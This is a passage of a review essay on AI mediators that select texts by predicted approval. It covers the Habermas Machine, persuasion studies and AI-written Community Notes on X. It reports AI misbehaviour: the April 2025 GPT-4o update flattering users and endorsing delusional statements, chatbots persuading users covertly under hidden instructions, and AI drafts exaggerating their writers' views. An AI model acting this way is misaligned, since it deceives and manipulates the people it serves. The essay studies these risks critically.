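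The other evidence against an effect caused by the mediator is that people did not measurably move in the direction its statements leaned. The researchers used a sentence encoder, a model that turns text into numbers, to place every opinion and group statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement with the claim. They then counted how many of each group's statements fell on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. Groups with more of these statements did not move significantly further toward the majority (p = 0.37).

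A similar test covered the virtual citizens' assembly, where 200 people discussed the same nine questions in small groups. Opinions on five questions shifted in a consistent direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. The analysis was exploratory, and the evidence was marginal for three of the five shifts, including the one on national pride.

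Pressure to join the majority doesn't easily explain these two shifts, because supporters started as a minority. Many people may have found the same arguments convincing. Or the machine may have favored the same side in group after group, which the second test checked for. Groups whose statements leaned toward a claim moved toward it slightly more often, but the relationship was not statistically significant (b = 0.11, p = 0.152).

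The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from about −0.04 to 0.26. If the figures are plain proportions, the share of members who moved toward a claim could have been anywhere from 4 percentage points lower to 26 points higher in a group whose statements all leaned that way than in a group with no such statements. The data are therefore compatible with no effect and with a large one. The placement of texts on the line was also imprecise (the placements of participants' own opinions correlated with their ratings at 0.64), which tends to hide a weak relationship. A statement can also be placed exactly in the middle and still present a better argument for one side.

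Tessler and colleagues accurately report in their 2026 paper that the analysis found no statistical relationship. The 2024 paper's summary says that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI," which is a stronger claim than the test can establish.

### Was approval partly earned by changing minds?

The more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later positions reflected what the rest of the group had thought at the start. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement helped people shift. But people may have moved toward the group first and then liked its statement for that reason. The researchers measured positions only at the start and end of the session, so they can't tell whether the approval or the shift came first.

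If changes of mind did raise ratings, the effect on average endorsement was probably small. Participants reported moving closer to the group in 30% of rounds. If each such move added a full point to the participant's rating, average endorsement would rise by 0.3 points. That is less than the 0.47-point gap between included and left-out participants in the 2022 study, but it could still decide which of several similar drafts wins.

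A participant might move because they learned something from the others' opinions, wanted to be in line with the group, or were persuaded by the text itself. The private format probably reduces the pressure to conform, but a hesitant reader can still see where the group stands from a statement that begins with "We believe".

To separate these causes, researchers could randomly assign groups to the following conditions, with the same amount of time and writing in each.

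| What participants read between the two surveys | What this condition adds to the one above |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the question | Starting point: the effect of answering twice |
| One another's opinions | Learning from others |
| The opinions and a count of how many people take each side | Pressure to conform |
| The opinions, the count and one randomly chosen draft | The effect of a shared text |
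| The opinions, the count and the draft with the highest predicted endorsement | The effect of selecting for approval |

The last two conditions would use the same writing model and differ only in how the draft was chosen, so any extra movement toward the text would come from selection. The researchers could also randomly assign each group one of two drafts that lean in opposite directions. If people moved toward whichever draft they received, the text must have caused the shift.

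Goyal and colleagues suggest also looking at the pattern of change. If everyone moves halfway to the average, a group converges but its members keep the same order, from most opposed to most supportive. If people reconsider individually, some former skeptics end up more supportive than some former supporters. Kendall's τ measures how well the order is preserved. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs of people who keep their order minus the share who swap, so it equals 1 if no pair swaps.

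In two large online deliberations, τ was lower among people who deliberated than among those who only retook the survey, on 97% of the questions in one and 93% in the other. This means that deliberation changed the order of participants' opinions more than retaking the survey did. Goyal and colleagues see this reshuffling as a sign of real reconsideration, whereas a uniform shift in opinion would fit conformity. But a lower τ wouldn't rule out persuasion by a mediator's text, because a text that convinces only some readers also changes the order.

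### Summaries and drafts can move readers

A text can change opinions without looking like an argument. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and the rest had none. Attitudes moved toward the summary's side by 0.25 standard deviations when it stressed benefits and 0.27 when it stressed harms.

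The effects on people's intentions and policy support were less consistent. Summaries of harms shifted both by about 0.2 standard deviations, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Placing a summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support. The researchers deliberately made every summary one-sided, so the study measures the effects of slanted summaries, not how common they are.

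AI-written drafts can also misrepresent the person they speak for, and that person may not mind. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model wrote another version from each person's rating, notes or paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

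Readers who didn't know which version was which, however, rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme.

This casts doubt on a reassuring result from the Habermas Machine trial. In two thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. In at least 27% of rounds, they must have said this while reporting that their view hadn't changed. The machine may have put their view into better words, but Röttger's writers felt much the same about paragraphs that made them look more extreme.

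Röttger and colleagues then measured persuasion with 7,996 new readers, who rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people had written alone. The difference was 2.87 points where the AI had changed readers' impressions most, and was not significant where it had changed them little. Some of this effect may be due to weak human writing rather than distortion, because the AI changed impressions most when the original paragraph was poor.

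The same team also used best-of-N selection to make drafts more accurate, generating several and keeping the one whose predicted stance was closest to that of the writer's own text. The selected drafts exaggerated people's stances by 3.4 points, down from 7.4, but the share of writers who preferred the AI draft fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The more accurate drafts seemed less clear and less confident, which probably made them less attractive.

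This is some of the most direct evidence that people can approve of a draft that doesn't faithfully represent their views, although each draft was written on behalf of one person rather than a divided group.

### When the AI only asks questions

Involving an AI system doesn't necessarily make people change their minds more. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed a policy in groups of three. Beforehand, each participant spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked neutral questions about their reasoning, wrote down their thoughts without help, or watched an unrelated video.

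By the end, opinions had moved by almost the same amount in all three conditions (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale), but the timing differed. People who talked to the chatbot moved 0.42 points before the discussion, compared with 0.24 for those who watched the video, and then moved less during the discussion. The gap between the two most distant members of their groups also narrowed somewhat more in the discussion, by 0.56 points compared with 0.37 in groups that had watched the video.

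The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral and never proposed a shared text, so it had no statement to move people toward. It is reassuring about this design that opinions moved equally far in total in both groups, though two groups can move equally far for different reasons. If the experiment had measured opinions only at the start and end, as the Habermas Machine trial did, the chatbot would have seemed to make no difference to how far they moved.

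### Open and covert persuasion

The effect of open persuasion is a rough upper limit on how far a group statement could move people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. AI systems instructed to persuade moved them 13.9 points more on a 100-point scale than a neutral chat did. Elite competitive debaters moved them 8.3 points.

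The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and moved people 4.2 points less.

A group statement has much less room for this. The Habermas Machine's statements averaged 126 words in the comparison with human mediators, less than half the 294 words of a single reply from the unrestricted persuaders. Participants read several statements per question, but the extra ones probably add few new claims.

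The effect of these conversations also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. If a group statement persuades people in the same way, ratings collected within the hour would measure the effect near its peak.

In one study, covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use moved opinion much less than a single openly persuasive conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a custom chatbot for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one version argued against each user's position on universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally. Support for a basic income of $1,500 a month moved 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily be chance, although a broader three-question measure showed a small effect. Other participants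 used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

One reason for the gap is that 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never encountered it. By contrast, everyone reads an AI mediator's statement, which is always about the question. But missed exposure explains only part of the gap, since the estimated effect was still small among people who did encounter the arguments.

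A side experiment in the same study is a closer match for mediation, because everyone stayed on topic and nobody announced an attempt to persuade. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had hidden instructions to present a more positive view to some participants, and it gave the others a balanced one. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

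| What people read | Shift in opinion, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Covert arguments over eight weeks, all assigned users (Velez and colleagues) | 0.03 |
| The same, users who encountered them (Velez and colleagues) | 0.07 |
| A slanted chat on an assigned topic (Velez and colleagues) | 0.17 |
| A slanted search summary (Xu and colleagues) | 0.25–0.27 |
| One openly persuasive conversation (Velez and colleagues) | 0.36 |

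The comparison is approximate because the topics and surveys differ. A slanted group statement would probably fall somewhere in the middle, since people read it attentively but it is short. If opinions on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a shift of 0.17 standard deviations is about a quarter of a point.

None of the systems in the table was trained on a group's endorsement. The researchers chose which side each text would favor, whereas a mediator has no assigned side and must satisfy people who disagree. The experiments therefore show how much a slanted text can change its readers' opinions, but not whether selecting for approval produces slanted texts.

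Velez and colleagues took the opening messages from 437 conversations in which a chatbot had tried to persuade users covertly, and had the chatbot answer them again with instructions to persuade openly. A publicly available reward model, standing in for users' preferences, scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. Selecting for approval might therefore remove heavy-handed argument while letting subtle argument through. However, the open replies may have scored lower just because they changed the subject, which a group statement wouldn't do.

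Researchers could test the effect of selection with a fairly inexpensive experiment. They could take the drafts that a mediator selected and rejected for the same group, show them to people who took no part in the discussion, and measure those readers' opinions before and after, as Röttger and colleagues did. If the selected drafts moved readers further than the rejected ones, selecting for approval would be favoring persuasive text.

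## Records from deployed systems: ChatGPT's feedback signal and AI-written Community Notes

ChatGPT and Community Notes on the social network X show what happened when companies let approval shape AI-written text for audiences far larger than any experiment's. Neither is an AI mediator. In ChatGPT, the approval came from individual users. AI-written Community Notes need approval from people who usually disagree, which is closer to a mediator's task.

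### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the updated model uncritically praised virtually any idea. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

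OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that during reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

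A small change in how the reward signals are weighted can cause this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 3 points higher on user feedback. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the honest answer scores 0.2 points higher overall. At 70% and 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

How much of the damage the clicks caused is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same update without the click data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky.

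The reason OpenAI's tests missed the problem is clearer. The new model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

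The user trial could hardly have caught the flaw, because it measured much the same thing the new reward signal encouraged. The Habermas Machine trial has a similar weakness. OpenAI has since promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when user tests look good.

### How Community Notes scores a text

Volunteers write Community Notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to propose notes, which volunteers rate in the same way.

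Li and colleagues give the core of the scoring model, which predicts the rating that a user u gives to a note n:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean and i_u is the rater term, which is higher for people who rate most notes generously. The product f_u × f_n is the viewpoint match, which raises the predicted rating when rater and note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways. The algorithm infers these leanings from past ratings, and on X they largely follow the political left and right. The note term, i_n, captures what remains, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

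In this invented example, a helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall mean is 0.5, and all the rater terms are zero. Nine left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1, and one right-leaning rater has a viewpoint of +1.

| Note | Each left-leaning rating | The right-leaning rating | Average | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
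| Popular on one side | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Popular on both sides | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lukewarm on both sides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The one-sided note has a high average because most of its raters lean left. In the model, the viewpoint match accounts for that high average, so the note term stays at zero. Only the second note gets a positive score, which is why the note term measures bridging. An average of the kind the 2022 mediator used would have given the first two notes similar scores.

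The third note also scores zero, so text that nobody minds won't succeed unless people on both sides call it helpful. In practice, the algorithm pulls every note term toward zero, and overcoming that pull takes many ratings, so a good note with few ratings can have a low score.

### Training a model on community ratings

Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 to train AI note writers on this score. A reward model would first predict how different types of users would rate a draft. The draft's expected note term, calculated from those predictions, would then be the reward in reinforcement learning. The design resembles the Habermas Machine, which makes predictions for individual people, but Li and colleagues' method would change the writing model itself instead of only choosing among drafts.

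Several members of X's Community Notes team co-wrote the proposal, which also contains the warnings mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues expected that training only to maximize the predicted score would quickly settle on "a safe, bland optimum". They also feared that a capable model could write persuasive but inaccurate notes by assembling seemingly solid evidence for nearly any claim. As remedies, they suggested giving extra reward to unusual approaches and having two AI systems debate a note's merits in front of its raters.

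*Supernotes*, an earlier project summarized in *Needs More Ratings* (2026), merges the notes that people have proposed for a post into a single text and scores the results with a model trained to predict helpfulness. It is probably the closest thing to an AI mediator in the Community Notes literature, because it combines several people's texts into one and selects for predicted approval. Its creators tested it on recruited participants, not on X.

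X has since trained a writing model on community feedback and put it into use. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the Community Writer, built by X's own team. One of its two writing models is CN Grok, a version of Grok given extra training based on what people had previously found helpful. Miller and colleagues don't name the training algorithm or the exact reward, so it is unclear whether CN Grok was trained with the kind of reinforcement learning that Li and colleagues proposed.

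Predicted approval also affects what happens before and after the writing:

- A model estimates which posts are likely to end up with a publicly shown note, and the system skips many of the others. On the largest list of candidate posts, it keeps only 17%.
- Each writing model produces up to three drafts. A small model trained on past ratings and outcomes picks the best one, favoring drafts that address the post's claim without adding opinion.
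- Another customized Grok model rejects drafts that seem unlikely to win a helpful verdict. Separate checks compare a draft with recent failures and look at whether its sources support it.
- Once a note has at least three ratings, a further model estimates its chances and may delete it.

In June 2026, the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000 of them. Raters approved about 3,600.

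### Quotas that depend on approval

X also limits how many notes each AI writer can submit per day, and the limit rises steeply with the writer's hit rate. Miller and colleagues define the hit rate as the number of notes with a helpful verdict minus the number with an unhelpful one, divided by all the notes that count. Recent notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict mostly don't count.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Net helpful notes per day at that rate |
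|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 |

Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% multiplies a writer's potential net output by twenty. Among human notes that attracted enough ratings, raters judged about 10.4% helpful and 9.0% unhelpful. The average human's hit rate is the difference between the two, or only 1.4%. An AI writer with that hit rate could submit about five notes a day.

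The quota therefore selects for approval even if nobody trains a model on ratings. Developers who find a style that raters like can publish much more of it, while less popular writers can publish almost nothing. Accuracy affects the quota only by influencing how raters judge the notes. A new AI writer must pass checks for working links, abusive language and opinionated wording before its notes can reach raters, but the link check doesn't require the linked page to support the claim.

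### How AI notes performed

The most careful comparison is Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). They ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026, using a Grok model for research and GPT-5-mini for writing. They had not trained either model on community ratings. They compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. The AI writer was at a disadvantage because it had to wait until enough users had flagged a post as possibly misleading, while people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Later notes get less exposure, and the AI notes received a median of 22 ratings compared with 51 for the human ones. Because the scoring model keeps scores low for notes with few ratings, a late note can have better ratings and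 still not appear.

On average, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all marked a larger share of the AI notes than of the human notes as helpful. After adjusting for differences between notes and between raters, Li and Bakker estimate that the AI notes had an advantage of about 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

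Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher on average than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18). When the same person rated an AI note and a human note differently, they preferred the AI note 54.4% of the time. The Habermas Machine's advantage over human mediators was similarly modest, at 56%.

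*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the policy institute R Street, covers all the notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and seems to reverse the first result. X showed 18.0% of the notes by AI writers and 8.9% of those by people. On political subjects, it showed 15.8% and 5.7%.

The two studies disagree mainly because R Street did not compare notes on the same posts. AI writers could write only about posts that X offered them, often ones that users had already asked about, while people could write about any post. About 18% of human notes also classified a post as not misleading, an option that AI writers don't have. R Street's figures describe what reached the public, but they can't show that an AI writer would do twice as well on a given post.

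R Street also calculated that, among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% of those by AI writers and 68.5% of those by people were rated helpful. It treats this rate as a measure of quality, but the rate leaves out notes on which the two political sides disagreed too sharply for a verdict, and a helpful verdict is itself a form of approval.

AI writers' share of the visible notes grew quickly. In the first three weeks of May 2026, according to the news site Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them. Indicator then attributed this power to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reported with Indicator's staff that X itself operated the bots behind most of the published notes. In September, six accounts running the Community Writer had produced 55% of all notes rated helpful. (X's paper leaves out a separate pilot in which people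 suggest changes to AI drafts, which De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied in 19,146 note versions.)

X's accounts owe some of this success to the number of notes they write. Only about 9% of their notes earned a helpful rating, in line with other leading bots and below some of the most prolific human writers. X can draft huge numbers of notes with its own models, while outsiders have to pay for access. DiResta also points out that X created the program partly to give up its power over what counts as misinformation, and now writes most of the notes that users see. Human raters still decide which notes appear.

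### What raters liked about AI notes

Contributors can attach reasons to their ratings, and these reasons suggest why the AI notes did well. In the field test, contributors praised the sources in 58.2% of favorable ratings on AI notes, compared with 51.2% for human notes on the same posts. In ratings that included some criticism, they called the AI note argumentative or biased 15.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% for human notes.

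The label "incorrect" appeared on 24.0% of the critical ratings for AI notes and 22.6% of those for human notes, a difference that could easily be chance. AI notes received fewer critical ratings overall, so the share of all raters who considered them wrong may still have been lower. The clearest advantages of AI notes were in sourcing and tone, and a note with good sourcing and tone can still be mistaken.

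Li and Bakker matched the cited websites to published reliability ratings. The AI writer's sources scored 3.48 for factual reporting on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.21 for the human writers' sources, which is some evidence of accuracy. But the ratings covered only 58% of the AI writer's links and 38% of the human writers' links, and a reliable source may not support the sentence that cites it.

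The most common complaint about AI notes was that they weren't needed. It appeared in 50.6% of the unhelpful ratings of AI notes that R Street examined, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. Raters marked AI writers down for accurate corrections to things that nobody had seriously claimed. In this case, approval was a useful measure of whether a note was needed, which a test of factual accuracy would have missed.

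### Approval and accuracy

AI writers also make plain factual errors. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found many AI notes that were wrong or lacked crucial context. One dated a video of a large protest in Boston in October 2025 to 2017. Another placed an event in September 2025 after the end of Donald Trump's presidency, although he was president again by then.

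Raters approved neither note, so the approval process filtered out both. The note about Boston still did harm, because people shared screenshots of it while it was a proposal, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated its claim. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the Community Notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That study predates AI writers and covers a subject with many authoritative sources, but it suggests that approved notes can be very reliable.

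In the more serious recorded failures, accurate notes didn't win approval. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update of the count. An automated news feed had entered the candidates' new totals in two steps a minute apart, and someone took a screenshot between them. Pratt had gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

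In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumors for several election cycles, looked at 60 proposed notes on posts making this claim. She found that 51 correctly debunked it, citing sources such as the county's official results. X showed none of the 60. The accurate notes had plenty of ratings, but almost all of them were held up because raters on the two sides disagreed. The posts had about 25 million views in total.

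DiResta later built her own AI note writer for the midterm elections. In October 2026, she wrote in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that an accurate and neutrally worded correction "is no guarantee that raters will publish it." That month, the media-monitoring company NewsGuard found that X had shown no note on 93.1% of the false election claims it examined, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Some notes may not have been shown because they received too few ratings, so the figure doesn't measure disagreement alone.

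The quotas give AI writers a reason to avoid such disputes. Suppose 20% of a writer's notes are rated helpful and none unhelpful, which allows it 500 notes a day. It then devotes half of its notes to accurate corrections of disputed election claims, and none of these gets a verdict despite having plenty of ratings. They still count as unsuccessful, so the writer's hit rate falls to 10% and its limit to 50 notes a day. The best strategy for the writer is therefore to correct claims that neither side cares to defend.

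Nobody has shown that AI writers follow this strategy on purpose, and their relatively high success rate on political subjects shows that they don't avoid politics altogether. But X's own system chooses posts partly by how likely a note is to succeed. This saves volunteers' time, which is how Miller and colleagues justify it, but it could also leave the most disputed falsehoods uncorrected.

There is no direct evidence yet on whether training for community approval makes notes less accurate or more bland. Miller and colleagues report approval, speed and the number of ratings used, but did not test accuracy themselves. Their system is well suited to such a test because, on a random 10% of posts, it could submit both a note by the ordinary Grok model and one by CN Grok. Professional fact-checkers could judge these pairs without knowing which model wrote which note. If CN Grok's notes won more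 approval but contained more errors, this would be the first real-world sign of the persuasive but inaccurate notes that Li and colleagues warned about.

### Notes correct claims, group statements speak for people

A Community Note corrects a claim about the world and can be checked against sources by anyone, whereas a group statement describes what its own raters think. Each participant knows their own views better than any fact-checker does, which should make their approval more informative, though they may be unable to check whether the statement describes the other participants' views correctly.

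The difference also matters for vagueness, because a note's only task is to address the post's claim, while a group statement has no such claim to address. Raters who found an AI note helpful most often said that it "addresses the claim directly". Participants may be more forgiving of a group statement that avoids the disputed question, so the neutral, specific notes that succeed on X are weak evidence that training for approval would keep group statements specific.

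A note doesn't have to mention the opinions of the people who rate it and is usually better without them, but a group statement that leaves out its members' opinions can erase a member's dissent. A mediator can't choose an easier topic, as an AI note writer can, but it can leave out the points on which the group disagrees.

Finally, X can choose to show no note, and most proposed notes never appear. This blocked the accurate corrections in the Los Angeles case, but it also kept the false note about Boston from appearing under the video. An AI mediator that always keeps its highest-scoring draft will produce a group statement even when none of the drafts represents the group well.

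## Fairness rules and minority weighting

A mediator that averages predicted endorsement may choose a text that one participant strongly dislikes if the others like it enough. The formula for combining scores is the easiest part of the system to change, because the writing model and the reward model can stay as they are. Most proposals for changing it aim to protect minorities, but they would also change which kinds of text win.

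### From the mean to the minimum

Bakker and colleagues used a family of welfare functions in which a single number, α, controls how much extra weight low scores get. If u₁ to uₙ are the predicted scores of n participants, the group score is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)).

When α = 0, W is the mean of the scores. When α = 1, it is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. As α approaches infinity, W approaches the lowest score in the group. Economists call the mean utilitarian and the minimum Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for the arrangement that is best for the worst-off person. According to Bakker and colleagues, every welfare function that meets six standard conditions belongs to this family.

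The table applies the three versions to the invented ratings of the speed-limit texts.

| Invented text | Mean (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Minimum (α = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific compromise | 4.67 | 4.48 | 3 |
| Vague text | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromise with praise | 5.17 | 5.00 | 3.5 |
| Compromise with a one-sided argument | 5.5 | 5.45 | 4.5 |

As before, the persuasive text wins under the mean and the vague text wins under the minimum. The persuasive text also wins under the product. The vague text overtakes the persuasive one only when α passes about 10, and the plain compromise doesn't win at any value of α.

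The persuasive text does well under so many settings because its argument raised the lowest rating most, from 3 to 4.5. A rule that favors the least satisfied participant gives the largest reward for raising that person's rating, whether the text does so by representing them better or by changing their mind.

### Why the choice made no difference in practice

Bakker and colleagues tested the three rules by having the mediator select statements by the mean, the product or the minimum and asking participants to rate them. Statements selected by the minimum were expected to have the highest lowest-in-group ratings, and those selected by the mean the highest average ratings. None of the rules showed the expected advantage. In the only comparison that differed reliably from chance, statements selected by the mean did better on the group's lowest rating than those selected by the minimum, the opposite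 of what was expected.

Their explanation is that selecting by the mean already helps the least satisfied participant. In the main test, the system that used the mean scored higher than all three alternatives on the group's lowest rating as well as its average. If both rules tend to favor the same statements, it will be hard to measure a difference between them.

Other explanations are plausible too. Selection of any kind had only a modest effect in that study, so the difference between two ways of selecting from the same 16 drafts was likely to be even smaller. In about half of the main test's rounds, everyone had started on the same side, so a fairness rule could make little difference. The minimum is also more exposed to prediction error because it depends on one person's predicted score, whereas errors in several predictions partly cancel out in an average.

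The reward model's training may have been a further obstacle, because it doesn't fix where each person's scale begins. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding three points to all of a participant's scores would leave every prediction about that person unchanged. Such a shift can't change which statement has the highest mean, because it raises every statement's total equally. But it can change who appears least satisfied and which statement has the highest minimum score, so the fairness rule may have been protecting the wrong person.

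The null result is therefore weak evidence about fairness rules in general, but it shows that changing the formula inside an existing mediator may achieve very little.

### How much weight minorities get

The Habermas Machine's simulated election avoids comparing scores between people, but it gives minorities no special protection. Tessler and colleagues suggest that designers could change the voting rule to amplify minority voices. In the 2024 study, they measured how much influence minorities already had.

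The measurement, which Chooi and colleagues describe, used text embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. The researchers divided each group into a majority and a minority by their answers to the initial question. A regression estimated which mixture of the members' opinions came closest to the winning statement's embedding. In a group split four to one, a proportional statement would draw 20% of its content from the lone dissenter.

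The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them. After participants wrote critiques, the revised statements gave the minority more weight than its numbers alone would, possibly because people who disagree with a statement have more to criticize.

This is encouraging, but Chooi and colleagues object that it holds only on average and guarantees nothing to the minority in any particular group. A machine that copied one randomly chosen member's opinion each time would look perfectly proportional over many groups, even though each statement ignored everyone else.

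Blair and Larson print three Habermas Machine statements next to the opinions behind them, and two repeat one participant's text almost word for word. On whether it is okay to use animals for food, the statement reproduces nearly all of one person's opinion, from the history of meat-eating to the need for nutritional supplements. Another participant accepted eating meat but called farming unethical on the whole and wanted to ban many of its methods. The statement mentions improving animal welfare but no bans. Three statements are too few to show how common this is, but the researchers chose these questions to cover different topics, not to expose copying.

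Embeddings also have trouble with disagreement. "We should lower the speed limit" and "We should not lower the speed limit" share almost all their content, so a statement could closely resemble a dissenter's opinion while rejecting it. Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because good common ground may be a new idea rather than a mixture of the original opinions.

By contrast, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for using AI in large-scale deliberation but warn that summaries by language models often underrepresent minority viewpoints, citing Zhu and colleagues (2025) among others. Both findings can be true. An ordinary summarizer has no step that checks each contributor's likely reaction, whereas the Habermas Machine predicts everyone's ranking. Its groups also had at most five members, so even a minority of one supplied a fifth of the text. A summarizer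 could easily omit a rare view from the thousands of contributions that Enríquez and colleagues consider. Proportional weight in a group of five is therefore weak evidence that minorities would get proportional weight in a group of a thousand.

### A fair lottery

Blair and Larson try to build fairness into the writing itself. They represent each participant by a language model prompted with that person's opinion, and assume that the more probable a text is under this model, the more the participant likes it. In principle, this measure is closer to faithful representation than an endorsement rating is, because it is based on what a person with this opinion would write rather than what they would enjoy reading.

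Their first method produces a lottery over complete statements instead of a single winner. It chooses the probabilities that maximize the product of the participants' expected scores, which puts the lottery in what economists call the core. A group of participants can object to a lottery if it could do better with its proportional share of the probability. Formally, a coalition S out of n people can object to lottery p if there is another lottery q for which

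(|S| / n) × score of q ≥ score of p

for every member of S, with a strict improvement for at least one. A lottery in the core leaves no coalition with such an objection.

Suppose three of five people want lower speed limits and two want no change, and each person scores their own side's statement 1 and the other side's 0. The mean rule always picks lower limits, so the two dissenters get 0. If they controlled two fifths of the probability, they could put it on no change and get an expected score of 0.4. The fair lottery gives them that score by picking lower limits 60% of the time and no change 40% of the time, so they no longer have grounds to object. If somebody proposed a compromise that all five scored 0.8, the lottery would pick it every time.

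The guarantee covers only the probabilities before the draw, so a group that needs one text may still get one that three of its five members reject. The calculation also requires a list of every possible statement, which is feasible only in toy examples. Blair and Larson tested it on artificial texts four steps long, with three choices at each step. For real text they would limit the statements they consider, and they prove that this can discard options everyone would have liked far better.

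### Writing for the least satisfied person

The second method looks for the single statement with the highest score for the least satisfied participant. It uses beam search, which builds the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it extends the four most promising unfinished texts and keeps the best four results.

Blair and Larson explain why a simpler, greedy method, which always takes the best next token, would tend to produce vague statements. After "Speed limits should be", the word "lower" displeases one participant and "unchanged" displeases another, so the safest continuation is something like "appropriate". A method that looks several words ahead could find "lower near schools but unchanged elsewhere", which starts with a word one participant dislikes but is acceptable to both as a whole. On this account, vagueness can come from choosing each word without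 looking ahead, as well as from what raters reward.

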